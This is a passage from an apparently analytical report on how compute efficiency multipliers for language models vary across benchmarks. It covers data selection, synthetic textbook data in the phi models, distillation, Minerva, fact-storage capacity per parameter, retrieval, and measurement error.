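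On standard tests, the benefit of Canon layers looks more even than the benefit of data selection. At 8 billion parameters, scores improved on 10 of the 13 tests, all but PIQA and two other common-sense tests. But Allen-Zhu calculated the token saving only for MMLU, so how the saving varies across benchmarks is unknown. The gains from Canon layers were also small, which leaves less room for differences between tests. They averaged 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters, while targeted selection raised the average of its ten tests by 3.2 points in the longer runs.

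The benefit was very uneven outside the standard tests. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed in about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1%. Some of these prompts were slightly longer than any text the models had trained on, so part of the gain may come from handling unfamiliar lengths.

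A more radical redesign can improve standard scores but damage recall, even when nobody selected it for a benchmark. Allen-Zhu also trained linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of keeping every token available. One of these, with 8 billion parameters and Canon layers, scored 67.9 on the standard average, slightly above the 67.1 of a comparable Transformer. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, it recalled the right birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the Transformer.

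### Limits of scale

Most of these experiments used far less compute than a leading commercial model. The longest BETR runs took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 300 times less than the common estimate for GPT-4. Mizrahi and colleagues also did not check whether BETR's improvements lasted through post-training.

The best share of text to keep grows with training compute. In Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP, but by 10^23 FLOP keeping 30% was better, according to the fitted curves. The best percentage to keep followed 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOP. In DCLM-RefinedWeb it followed 6 × 10^−3 × C^0.14. At GPT-4's estimated compute, the first formula would keep about 85% of the text and the second about 21%. Keeping 85% would leave almost no selection that could favour one benchmark over another. Neither formula is supported by results from models anywhere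 near that size.

Small experiments can also miss a real gain. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The benefit became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better text, and Allen-Zhu could not tell whether the additional tokens or the better text was responsible.

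How well small models predict the results of larger ones depends on the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two text collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. About 80% of the predictions were right when the larger models were compared by their average score on ten benchmarks. For ARC-Easy, consistent predictions needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the winner better than a trivial guess were partly trained versions of the large models themselves. A later audit of the same data, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), found that no measure of agreement between small and large models could guarantee a choice within 5 points of the best collection on an individual benchmark.

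## Training data aimed at code, mathematics and textbook-style exercises

A filter such as BETR only selects from existing pages. Developers who want a model to do well at one skill can also rewrite those pages or have another model write new ones. Data aimed at a single skill account for some of the largest multipliers in Davidson and colleagues' survey. In one experiment, training on such data also caused a large loss of factual knowledge.

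### How developers make the data

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, combined filtered and generated data to train phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python. They started with 35 billion tokens of public code, much of which was poor training material because it depended on other files or did little more than set constants. They used GPT-4 to rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples, then used a classifier trained on those ratings to cut the collection to about 6 billion tokens. With GPT-3.5, they generated up to 1 billion tokens of textbook passages and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model tends to repeat itself when asked for a textbook many times, so the researchers varied the topic and intended reader of each passage and the function name in each exercise.

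*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger version of this process, which produced 50 kinds of data totalling about 400 billion tokens. Models turned passages from web pages, books and code into exercises and discussions, then criticised and revised their own drafts. They also wrote instructions that existing code would satisfy. The researchers collected questions from the web, had a model answer each one several times, and dropped those whose answers all agreed (too easy) or all differed (too hard or unclear).

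Abdin and colleagues argue that rewritten text is easier to learn from because it puts the steps of a mathematics solution before the answer. A person may write the final answer first, and a model that processes text from left to right must then predict it without having seen the steps.

Another method is distillation. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate its multiplier at about 10.

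### Phi-1 on old and new programming problems

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and processed about 54 billion tokens, counting repeats, so it took about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The table applies the same formula to other programming models that Gunasekar and colleagues list. The last column gives the models' scores on 50 new problems written by a team with no access to phi-1's exercises. GPT-4 graded the answers.

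| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 1.2 × 10^21 | 12.8 | 19 |
| CodeGen, 16.1 billion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 29.3 | 38 |
| StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 33.6 | 51 |
| Phi-1 before the exercises | 4.0 × 10^20 | 29 | 37 |
| Phi-1 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 50.6 | 52 |

Phi-1 beat StarCoder on HumanEval with about 220 times less compute, so its multiplier is over 220. Using PaLM-Coder as the baseline would raise the lower bound to about 6,000, because that model took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and scored only 35.9. But PaLM-Coder was built from a general language model, and much of its compute went into skills that HumanEval doesn't test. StarCoder is a fairer baseline, although it covers many programming languages while phi-1 specialises in Python.

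Phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank from 17 points on HumanEval to 1 on the new problems. The two scales differ, since HumanEval counts only working programs and GPT-4 gave partial credit on the new problems. Extending a line through the two CodeGen models on each test converts both results to an efficiency multiplier, about 19,000 on HumanEval and 2,200 on the new problems. Neither figure is reliable, because both lines extend far beyond the largest CodeGen model and an error of 5 points on the new problems would change the second figure almost threefold. Still, the drop suggests that a good part of the HumanEval gain was specific to problems of that kind.

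Gunasekar and colleagues divided HumanEval's 164 problems by whether phi-1's training exercises contained a close match in structure and meaning. On the 71 problems with a match, phi-1 scored 81.7% and StarCoder, with a helpful prompt, scored 57.7%. On the other 93, phi-1 scored 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%. When they removed over 40% of the exercises, including some only vaguely similar to HumanEval, and retrained phi-1, its score on the full benchmark fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5%.

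Practice on similar exercises therefore explains most of phi-1's lead, but not how it roughly equalled StarCoder on unfamiliar problems with much less compute. The exercises also seem to have helped with tasks they did not include. Gunasekar and colleagues show phi-1 writing better programs with graphics libraries absent from the exercises, although they give examples rather than scores. The model remained weak at less common libraries, and grammatical mistakes in a prompt substantially reduced its performance.

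### Counting the stronger model's compute

The figure of 220 leaves out the compute used by GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, writing the 1.2 billion tokens took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as phi-1's own training. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that training GPT-3.5 took far more, between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

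| Compute counted for phi-1 | Total (FLOP) | StarCoder's compute divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4.2 × 10^20 | 220 |
| Also the writing of the data | 8.3 × 10^20 | 110 |
| Also the training of GPT-3.5 | Over 3 × 10^23 | Under 0.3 |

Researchers usually count only the first row. The stronger model, often called the teacher, normally already exists and has many other uses, and its developer may not disclose its compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the student's understated compute then appears in the statistics as a large efficiency gain.

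Which row to use depends on the question. A company that can already use GPT-3.5 saves compute by training on its output, and the second row shows that saving. Someone forecasting how much compute it takes to reach a new level of ability should count at least a share of the teacher's training compute. If a thousand projects like phi-1 split GPT-3.5's training compute equally, phi-1's figure would be between about 30 and 80.

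Orca is the clearest example of the problem, because ChatGPT came from the same family of models that taught Orca. A student that only equals its teacher cannot save compute overall if all of the teacher's training is counted. The problem is less clear-cut for Phi-4, which outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and MATH (80.4 to 74.6), so on those tests its developers did more than copy an existing ability into a smaller model.

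### Programming gains and factual losses

After phi-1, Microsoft applied the same approach to training data to general models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 outscored Llama 65B, a much larger general model, at programming and nearly matched phi-1, although its training also covered ordinary language.

For the next generation of phi models, the developers deliberately gave up some factual knowledge. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), they removed pages such as a football result from a particular day to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning, though such pages might be useful for training a large model. The report compares the phi models with others under a single testing procedure. TriviaQA is the trivia test used in the BETR experiments.

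| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 59.0 | 45.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 28.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 60.4 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral | 45 billion | 37.8 | 82.2 |

Phi-2 scored 21 points higher than Mixtral on programming and 37 points lower on trivia. A version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions scored much like phi-3, so the pattern isn't unique to Microsoft's data.

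Abdin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text and compared it with phi-3-medium. The synthetic-text model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Converting these differences into multipliers requires assuming equal training compute and choosing a baseline slope. One option is the slope between phi-3-mini and phi-3-medium, which took about 5.4 times as much compute. For comparison, the last column uses the HumanEval slope from the CodeGen models and the TriviaQA slope from the BETR experiments, where ten times as much text added 10.1 points.

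| Test | Change in score | Multiplier, phi-3 slope | Multiplier, other slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.1 | 240 | 17 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

These figures are rough. The phi-3 slopes come from finished models, while the experiment compared models before post-training. The 240 is also inflated because size made little difference to phi-3's HumanEval score. Still, the two multipliers are at least 200-fold apart under every combination of slopes. Because one score rose and the other fell, flat baselines alone don't explain this gap, although they do explain many of the spreads in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

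Much of the factual loss was avoidable. When half of the training text consisted of rewritten web pages, the drop in TriviaQA score shrank to 7.7 points and the HumanEval gain rose slightly, to 13.3. Rewriting evidently keeps facts that invented exercises leave out. The final phi-4 recipe drew 40% of its training tokens from synthetic text, 15% from rewritten web pages, 15% from filtered web pages, 20% from code and 10% from sources such as books and academic papers. Before post-training, phi-4 scored 7.8 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and only 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, though it had also trained on about twice as many tokens.

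The finished phi-4's gains in science and mathematics evidently did not carry over to every other skill. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Some of the decline from phi-3 may come from post-training meant to reduce invented answers, since a model earns no credit for declining to answer. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, phi-4 scored 63.0, while Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, scored 78.7.

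### Mathematics and the slope of the baseline

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva by further training Google's PaLM models on mathematical text. They assembled 38.5 billion tokens, a little over half from scientific papers and the rest from web pages containing mathematical notation, and preserved the formulas that ordinary web-page cleaning often strips out. They also mixed in 5% general text.

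The table gives the scores behind Davidson and colleagues' multipliers. OCWCourses contains university problems in science and mathematics, and the last row covers the technical subjects in MMLU.

| Test | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B | PaLM 540B | Multiplier for the data | Data and majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 1,700 | 1.2 million |
| OCWCourses | 1.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 67 | 2,400 |
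| GSM8K | 4.1 | 16.2 | 56.5 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU, technical subjects | 22.0 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 5 | 12 |

Davidson and colleagues summarise the results as multipliers of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and over 67 on mathematics benchmarks, or over 2,000 on mathematics with voting. These labels are misleading, because GSM8K is a mathematics test with a multiplier of only 5, and OCWCourses includes chemistry and physics. The high multipliers are on the two tests where PaLM scored lowest.

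Minerva 8B gained similar amounts on three of the tests: 12.6 points on MATH, 12.1 on GSM8K and 13.6 on MMLU's technical subjects. But about 67 times as much compute had raised PaLM's score by only 7 points on MATH, compared with 52 on GSM8K. At this model size, differences in how much PaLM's scores rose with compute therefore explain nearly all of the difference between a multiplier of 5 and one of 1,700.

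Gains in points also differed at the largest model size, where training on the mathematical text raised PaLM 540B's score by 24.8 points on MATH but only 2.3 on GSM8K. GSM8K's problems use everyday language and simple arithmetic, so text with its formulas preserved may teach a capable model little that it needs for them. These gains are better evidence than the multipliers of a real difference in what the data taught.

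Majority voting has a model write many solutions and submit the most common answer. Much of its benefit did not depend on training on mathematical text. On GSM8K, voting raised the original PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, nearly as large a gain as Minerva's (58.8% to 78.5%). A multiplier for the data should therefore come from comparing models with voting used for both or for neither. Voting also required up to 256 solutions per problem, and the multiplier doesn't include that extra compute.

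Minerva's mathematical ability extended to new questions. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam from May 2022, equal to the national average of the year before, and the largest version scored 65%. Lewkowycz and colleagues also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and found that it was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Their main results cover only technical subjects, so they don't show how the extra training affected skills such as reading comprehension.

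In 2024, phi-4 scored 80.4 on MATH after about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, a third of what PaLM 540B took. The largest Minerva had scored 33.6, or 50.3 with voting. Phi-4 combined targeted pretraining with post-training, so the improvement has no single cause, and the comparison leaves out the compute of phi-4's teacher models. Abdin and colleagues also tested phi-4 on the American AMC mathematics contests from November 2024, held after they had finished collecting training data. It outscored much larger models, which suggests that its gains in mathematics were not limited to familiar test questions.

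### How much of algorithmic progress is better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually attribute any improvement that extra compute can't explain to better methods. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of this improvement comes from data. Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to training text chosen or written for the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 would probably know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, much of it apparently from AI developers.

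The essay makes exceptions for reinforcement learning and some newer designs, and by its own account offers no detailed evidence. It proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data matters more.

Ho largely agrees with Millidge, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case. But some studies tried to exclude models trained that way and still found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that such data explains all of it. The other explanation is that some design changes save more compute as models grow. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, attributes most of the pretraining gains of the past decade to such changes. However, those experiments measured how well models predict text, which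 data written to improve exam answers may do little to improve. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by design changes that help only at larger scales.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment close to the one Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection. They trained small models on the combinations, with at most 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Six years of improvement gave a multiplier of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

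The two gains multiply to about 44 times, but switching both at once gave only about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the gains are mostly independent, which they base on the finding that adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, so it mainly tests the value of better filtering. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less in large models, which have room for text of mixed quality. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small models cannot show.

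Better data is also the largest factor in a rougher calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, examines nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost to train. The essay attributes the saving to factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are guesses, chosen to show that a plausible combination reaches 600. The essay estimates that learning algorithms have improved by no more than about 10 times since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and its proper tuning.

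The share of the gains due to data also depends on the benchmark. In the experiment with yearly recipes, the Pile, a later collection that includes code, medical papers and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 web text. The researchers think little of this specialised material helps with English multiple-choice questions, and they expect very different multipliers on tests of programming or problem-solving. Phi-4's developers saw the effect of synthetic text reverse between benchmarks. It would count as rapid progress on HumanEval but as a large step backwards on TriviaQA.

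## Why instruction following gains more than factual knowledge

Synthetic exercises made Microsoft's phi models better at programming and worse at trivia. One explanation for gaps like this is that a little of the right training can change how a model responds to requests, but a model has to store each fact separately. If so, new techniques should produce large compute multipliers on instruction following and small ones on factual recall, including on newly written tests.

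### Ability drawn out or ability added

A pretrained model has learned to continue text. Given "Name three rivers in France", it may continue with "Name three rivers in Spain", because such lines appear together on school worksheets. More pretraining makes the model better at predicting the rest of the worksheet but does little to make it answer. Fine-tuning on example answers changes what kind of text the model produces, and it takes little compute. Getting the same improvement from extra pretraining would take far more compute, so the estimated efficiency multiplier for fine-tuning is very large.

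On this account, the model already contains the information about the rivers, and fine-tuning only trains it to use that information in its answers. InstructGPT's results partly support this explanation, because a good prompt alone greatly improved GPT-3's answers without changing any of its parameters.

A newer example comes from Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 short factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when they came with no added instructions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a short instruction to treat the test as a guessing game. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%, although the models had not changed.

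InstructGPT also provides evidence against the account. Demonstrations and reinforcement learning, the two steps behind the figure of over 3,900, each added a large gain to that from the prompt. Either the prompt was a poor way to draw out the ability, or the training added something new, such as information about what the contractors liked. If pretrained models, given good prompts and many attempts, still failed at requests that fine-tuned models handle easily, that would be strong evidence against the account. Phi-4's weakness at following precise instructions also shows that some kinds of post-training draw out the ability less well than others.

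Two studies from 2026 suggest that, on factual questions, reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 30 models with their thinking modes on and off. Thinking raised the score in 18 cases, and the average change was 2.3 points. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones, as expected if thinking helps a model find a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one.

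In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) located and disabled small sets of components that a model needed to answer a question about one fact in one format, such as multiple choice. Direct answers in that format became much less accurate, but chain-of-thought reasoning recovered most of the loss. Disabling the components for *other* formats hurt chain-of-thought answers more than direct ones. Reasoning therefore seems to use versions of the fact that the model stored for other kinds of question.

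Neither study shows whether reinforcement learning teaches models new mathematics and programming skills or draws out skills they already have. The finding that small models benefit less fits the second explanation, since a model can learn only if some of its attempts succeed. But a model that builds on occasional successes could still gain skills it did not have before.

### How many facts fit in a model

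In 2024, Allen-Zhu and a co-author measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so a model could learn them only by memorizing them.

They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. From each model's loss on the names and attributes, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Storing one of D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits, so a birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits and one of 263 employers takes about 8.

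When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they could store about 1 bit per parameter. The network's depth and width made little difference. The models could also use the facts to answer questions after fine-tuning, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

Each biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, so it could hold

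14 billion ÷ 47.6 ≈ 290 million biographies,

or about half as many if it saw each fact only 100 times. Allen-Zhu believes that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, though this is an estimate from word counts.

The figure of 2 bits depends on the conditions:

| Condition | Effect on stored knowledge |
|---|---|
| Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training | Almost none |
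| Rounding each parameter to 4 bits | Falls to 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Llama or Mistral design, 100 presentations | Up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2's design |
| Mixture of experts, 32 experts | 1.3 times less |
| Seven parts junk text to one part useful, 100 presentations | 20 times less |
| The same, with a tag marking the useful text | 2 times less |

*How much can language models memorize?* (2026) estimates a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on data with no general patterns to learn. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the multipliers for instruction following.

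These results also show why facts are expensive to learn. Suppose a model has seen each fact 100 times and stores 1 bit per parameter. Its developer could double the number of stored facts in two ways:

- **Train the same model for longer.** Twice as many facts, each shown 1,000 times, means 20 times as much text and 20 times the compute.
- **Double the model's size.** Twice as many facts, each still shown 100 times, means twice as much text for twice as many parameters, or 4 times the compute.

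Using a larger model takes one-fifth as much compute as the alternative, at least when the text contains only facts. Neither option saves compute on a scale comparable to fine-tuning a model to follow instructions.

### The best model size for facts and for code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that learning facts also favours larger models in more ordinary pretraining. They used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text. They looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to each of 19 tests. Knowledge questions favoured larger models than a standard formula recommends, while code favoured smaller ones trained on more text.

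The training text could have caused this difference, because about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied those shares and trained 16 models on each new mixture. Giving a skill a larger share of the text increased the best model size for that skill. But when knowledge and code had equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters. The best sizes matched only when code was about 2.1 times as common as factual text.

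Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A program can follow general rules that apply to many problems, whereas knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. But they checked this only at their smallest compute budget. The best model size was also larger for tests covering many programming languages than for tests of Python alone, so the contrast between facts and code is not absolute.

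These findings mean a developer can change a model's relative scores on different benchmarks without inventing a new technique. Using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text can improve programming but weaken factual recall. A coding benchmark would then show an efficiency gain, while a trivia benchmark would show a loss.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

If storage limits factual recall, letting a model look up text should help far more with facts than with reasoning. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They pretrained five models with 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, then let the models search the pretraining data when answering questions. A search program found the 100 passages most similar to each question, and a small model ranked them by relevance.

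The first multiplier in the table compares the compute estimated from a sigmoid fitted to the MMLU scores without retrieval with the compute each model actually used. Some of the original models scored above or below the fitted curve, which distorts this ratio, so the last column uses the curve for both compute figures.

| Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier along the curve |
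|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published multipliers have a geometric mean of 4.7. Fang and colleagues interpret the rise from 5.3 to 7.2 as a sign that retrieval works better with a better base model. But when both figures come from the curve, the rise disappears, and the benefit shrinks with scale and levels off at about 4. With only five models, neither pattern is certain.

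The MMLU gain barely changed when the models could search only about as much text as they had trained on. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that was available during pretraining but that the models had not learned.

Retrieval had very different effects on other tests. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained separately. SimpleQA is the original version of the factual test that Epoch AI uses, and Math-500 is a set of competition math problems.

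| Test | Alone | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Math-500 | 48.7 | 56.8 | 8.1 |
| MMLU | 71.6 | 77.7 | 6.1 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 34.8 | 4.2 |

A SimpleQA question asks for one fact, and over 70% of the answers are on Wikipedia. Once the search finds the right passage, the model only has to copy the answer. On Math-500, a passage may explain a useful method, but the model still has to carry out the calculation. Majority voting adds no information, yet without retrieval it raised the Math-500 score to 55.9, almost as high as retrieval did. Some of the gain from retrieval came from passages that contained the test problems, but a clear gain remained after the researchers removed them.

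The results within MMLU fit the storage account less well. Retrieval had a mean multiplier of 5.8 on science and mathematics subjects but 2.4 on the humanities. Differences in slope do not explain this, because the smallest model also gained more points on the science and mathematics questions (12.5 compared with 7.4). Fang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may supply facts and also help a model work through a problem.

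Limited storage capacity cannot fully explain Llama's score of 1.5 on SimpleQA, because by Allen-Zhu's estimate, a model of that size could store everything in Wikipedia. Some of the failures may be refusals, and the model probably saw many of these facts only a few times, among large amounts of unrelated text. In the biography experiments, such conditions reduced storage far below 2 bits per parameter.

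### Small models in 2026

If the storage account is right, small new models should match large older ones on reasoning but trail them on factual recall. Recent scores mostly fit this prediction. One of the tests, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

| Models compared | Reasoning or general ability | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B and the older Qwen3 4B | 27 and 18 (Intelligence Index) | 12.8% and 12.7% (AA-Omniscience) |
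| Inkling Small and the larger Inkling | 89% and 87% (GPQA Diamond) | 31% and 40% (AA-Omniscience) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and an Alibaba model from July 2025 | 82% and 80% (GPQA Diamond) | 20% and 40% (SimpleQA Verified) |

The two models in the first pair, from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), are the same size. The newer model gained 9 points on the general index but almost nothing on recall. When it did not answer a recall question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 80% of the time rather than declining, so excessive caution does not explain its low recall. It also wrote far more text than its predecessor on the general tests, so the 9 points do not come from training alone.

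Thinking Machines makes both Inkling and Inkling Small, which has less than a third of Inkling's parameters. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, Inkling Small scored slightly higher in science, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored 9 points lower on factual recall.

The third pair comes from Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The older model has the same release date as the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, which is almost seven times as large as Qwen 3.5 Flash. The gap in recall may be overstated, because Epoch AI suspects that another Qwen3 model had seen the test's questions, and the older model may also have seen them. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists a GPQA Diamond score of only 51% for that much larger 2024 model.

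Size also affects factual knowledge when general ability is equal. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on the Intelligence Index. On AA-Omniscience, in a score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, Qwen3.5 27B got −42 and GPT-5 got −10. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got −30, so size accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

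Li's broader comparison tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on up to 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li then estimated how accuracy varied with both model size and release date. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points, but being released a month later at the same size added only 0.13 points (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33).

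The model size needed for a given factual score fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year (interval roughly 0.9 to 1.8). Li contrasts this with the "Densing Law", an estimate that the size needed for a given level of general capability halves every 3.5 months, or falls nearly 11-fold a year. These rates describe model size rather than training compute. Developers' published scores show a similar divide. At constant size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month, MMLU by 0.6 and SimpleQA by 0.03.

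A typical open-weight model with 27 billion parameters answers about 47% of the factual questions, according to Li's fitted line. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 68.6%.

This dependence on size comes partly from how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. SimpleQA's developers did not select questions that way, but the benchmark's near-zero trend comes from only ten models. Refusals also distort Li's scores. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

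### Room for denser storage

A method that stored many more facts in the same number of parameters would be evidence against this explanation, and the biography experiments suggest that one is possible. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits barely affected storage, so the models were using only about 2 of the 8 bits available. Simply tagging the useful text, as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised storage tenfold when most of the text was junk, though only in an artificial setting.

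Mixture-of-experts models already weaken the link between stored facts and training compute. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each piece of text, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. An ordinary model that matched the 32-expert model's storage would need about nine times as much compute to train. In Li's data, too, the total number of parameters in such models predicted factual recall better than the number in use at one time. Even with a limit on facts per parameter, then, a technique can provide a sizeable compute multiplier for factual knowledge if it adds parameters without adding much computation.

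Choosing better training text can also help. When Apple's researchers selected web pages for TriviaQA alone, the multiplier on that test was over 10. Their models may have had plenty of room to store more facts, or they may have learned facts from the selected pages in place of facts that TriviaQA does not cover.

Models may also waste space by storing the same fact more than once. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 simple facts through the training of a model with 7 billion parameters, using six question formats. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact that the model could already retrieve in one format was not available in another format it had learned to handle. If models store separate versions of a fact for different formats, training that encouraged them to use one version for all formats could free space for other facts.

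## Errors from score floors, score ceilings and small samples

Even if a technique saved the same share of compute on every benchmark, its measured multipliers would differ because every score contains some random error. Differences between benchmarks are evidence about skills only when they are larger than this error alone would produce. The size of the resulting error in a multiplier depends mostly on how steeply the baseline score rises with compute.

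### From an error in the score to an error in compute

Over a short stretch, the baseline curve is nearly straight. If it rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, a score that is e points too high makes the matching compute on the curve e/s powers of ten too high:

error in log₁₀(compute) = error in score ÷ slope of the baseline curve.

The multiplier is then wrong by a factor of 10^(e/s).

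Consider a test of 200 four-choice questions, about as many as GPQA Diamond has, with the baseline curve

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × sigmoid(2 × (log₁₀ C − c)).

Here C is training compute, c is the point where the curve is steepest, and sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). Guessing scores 25%. The slope is 1.5 × q × (1 − q), where q is the sigmoid's value. A score of p on 200 questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200), because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score.

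| Score | Standard error (points) | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | Error in multiplier (factor) | Largest ÷ smallest of ten multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 50 |
| 62.5% | 3.4 | 37.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

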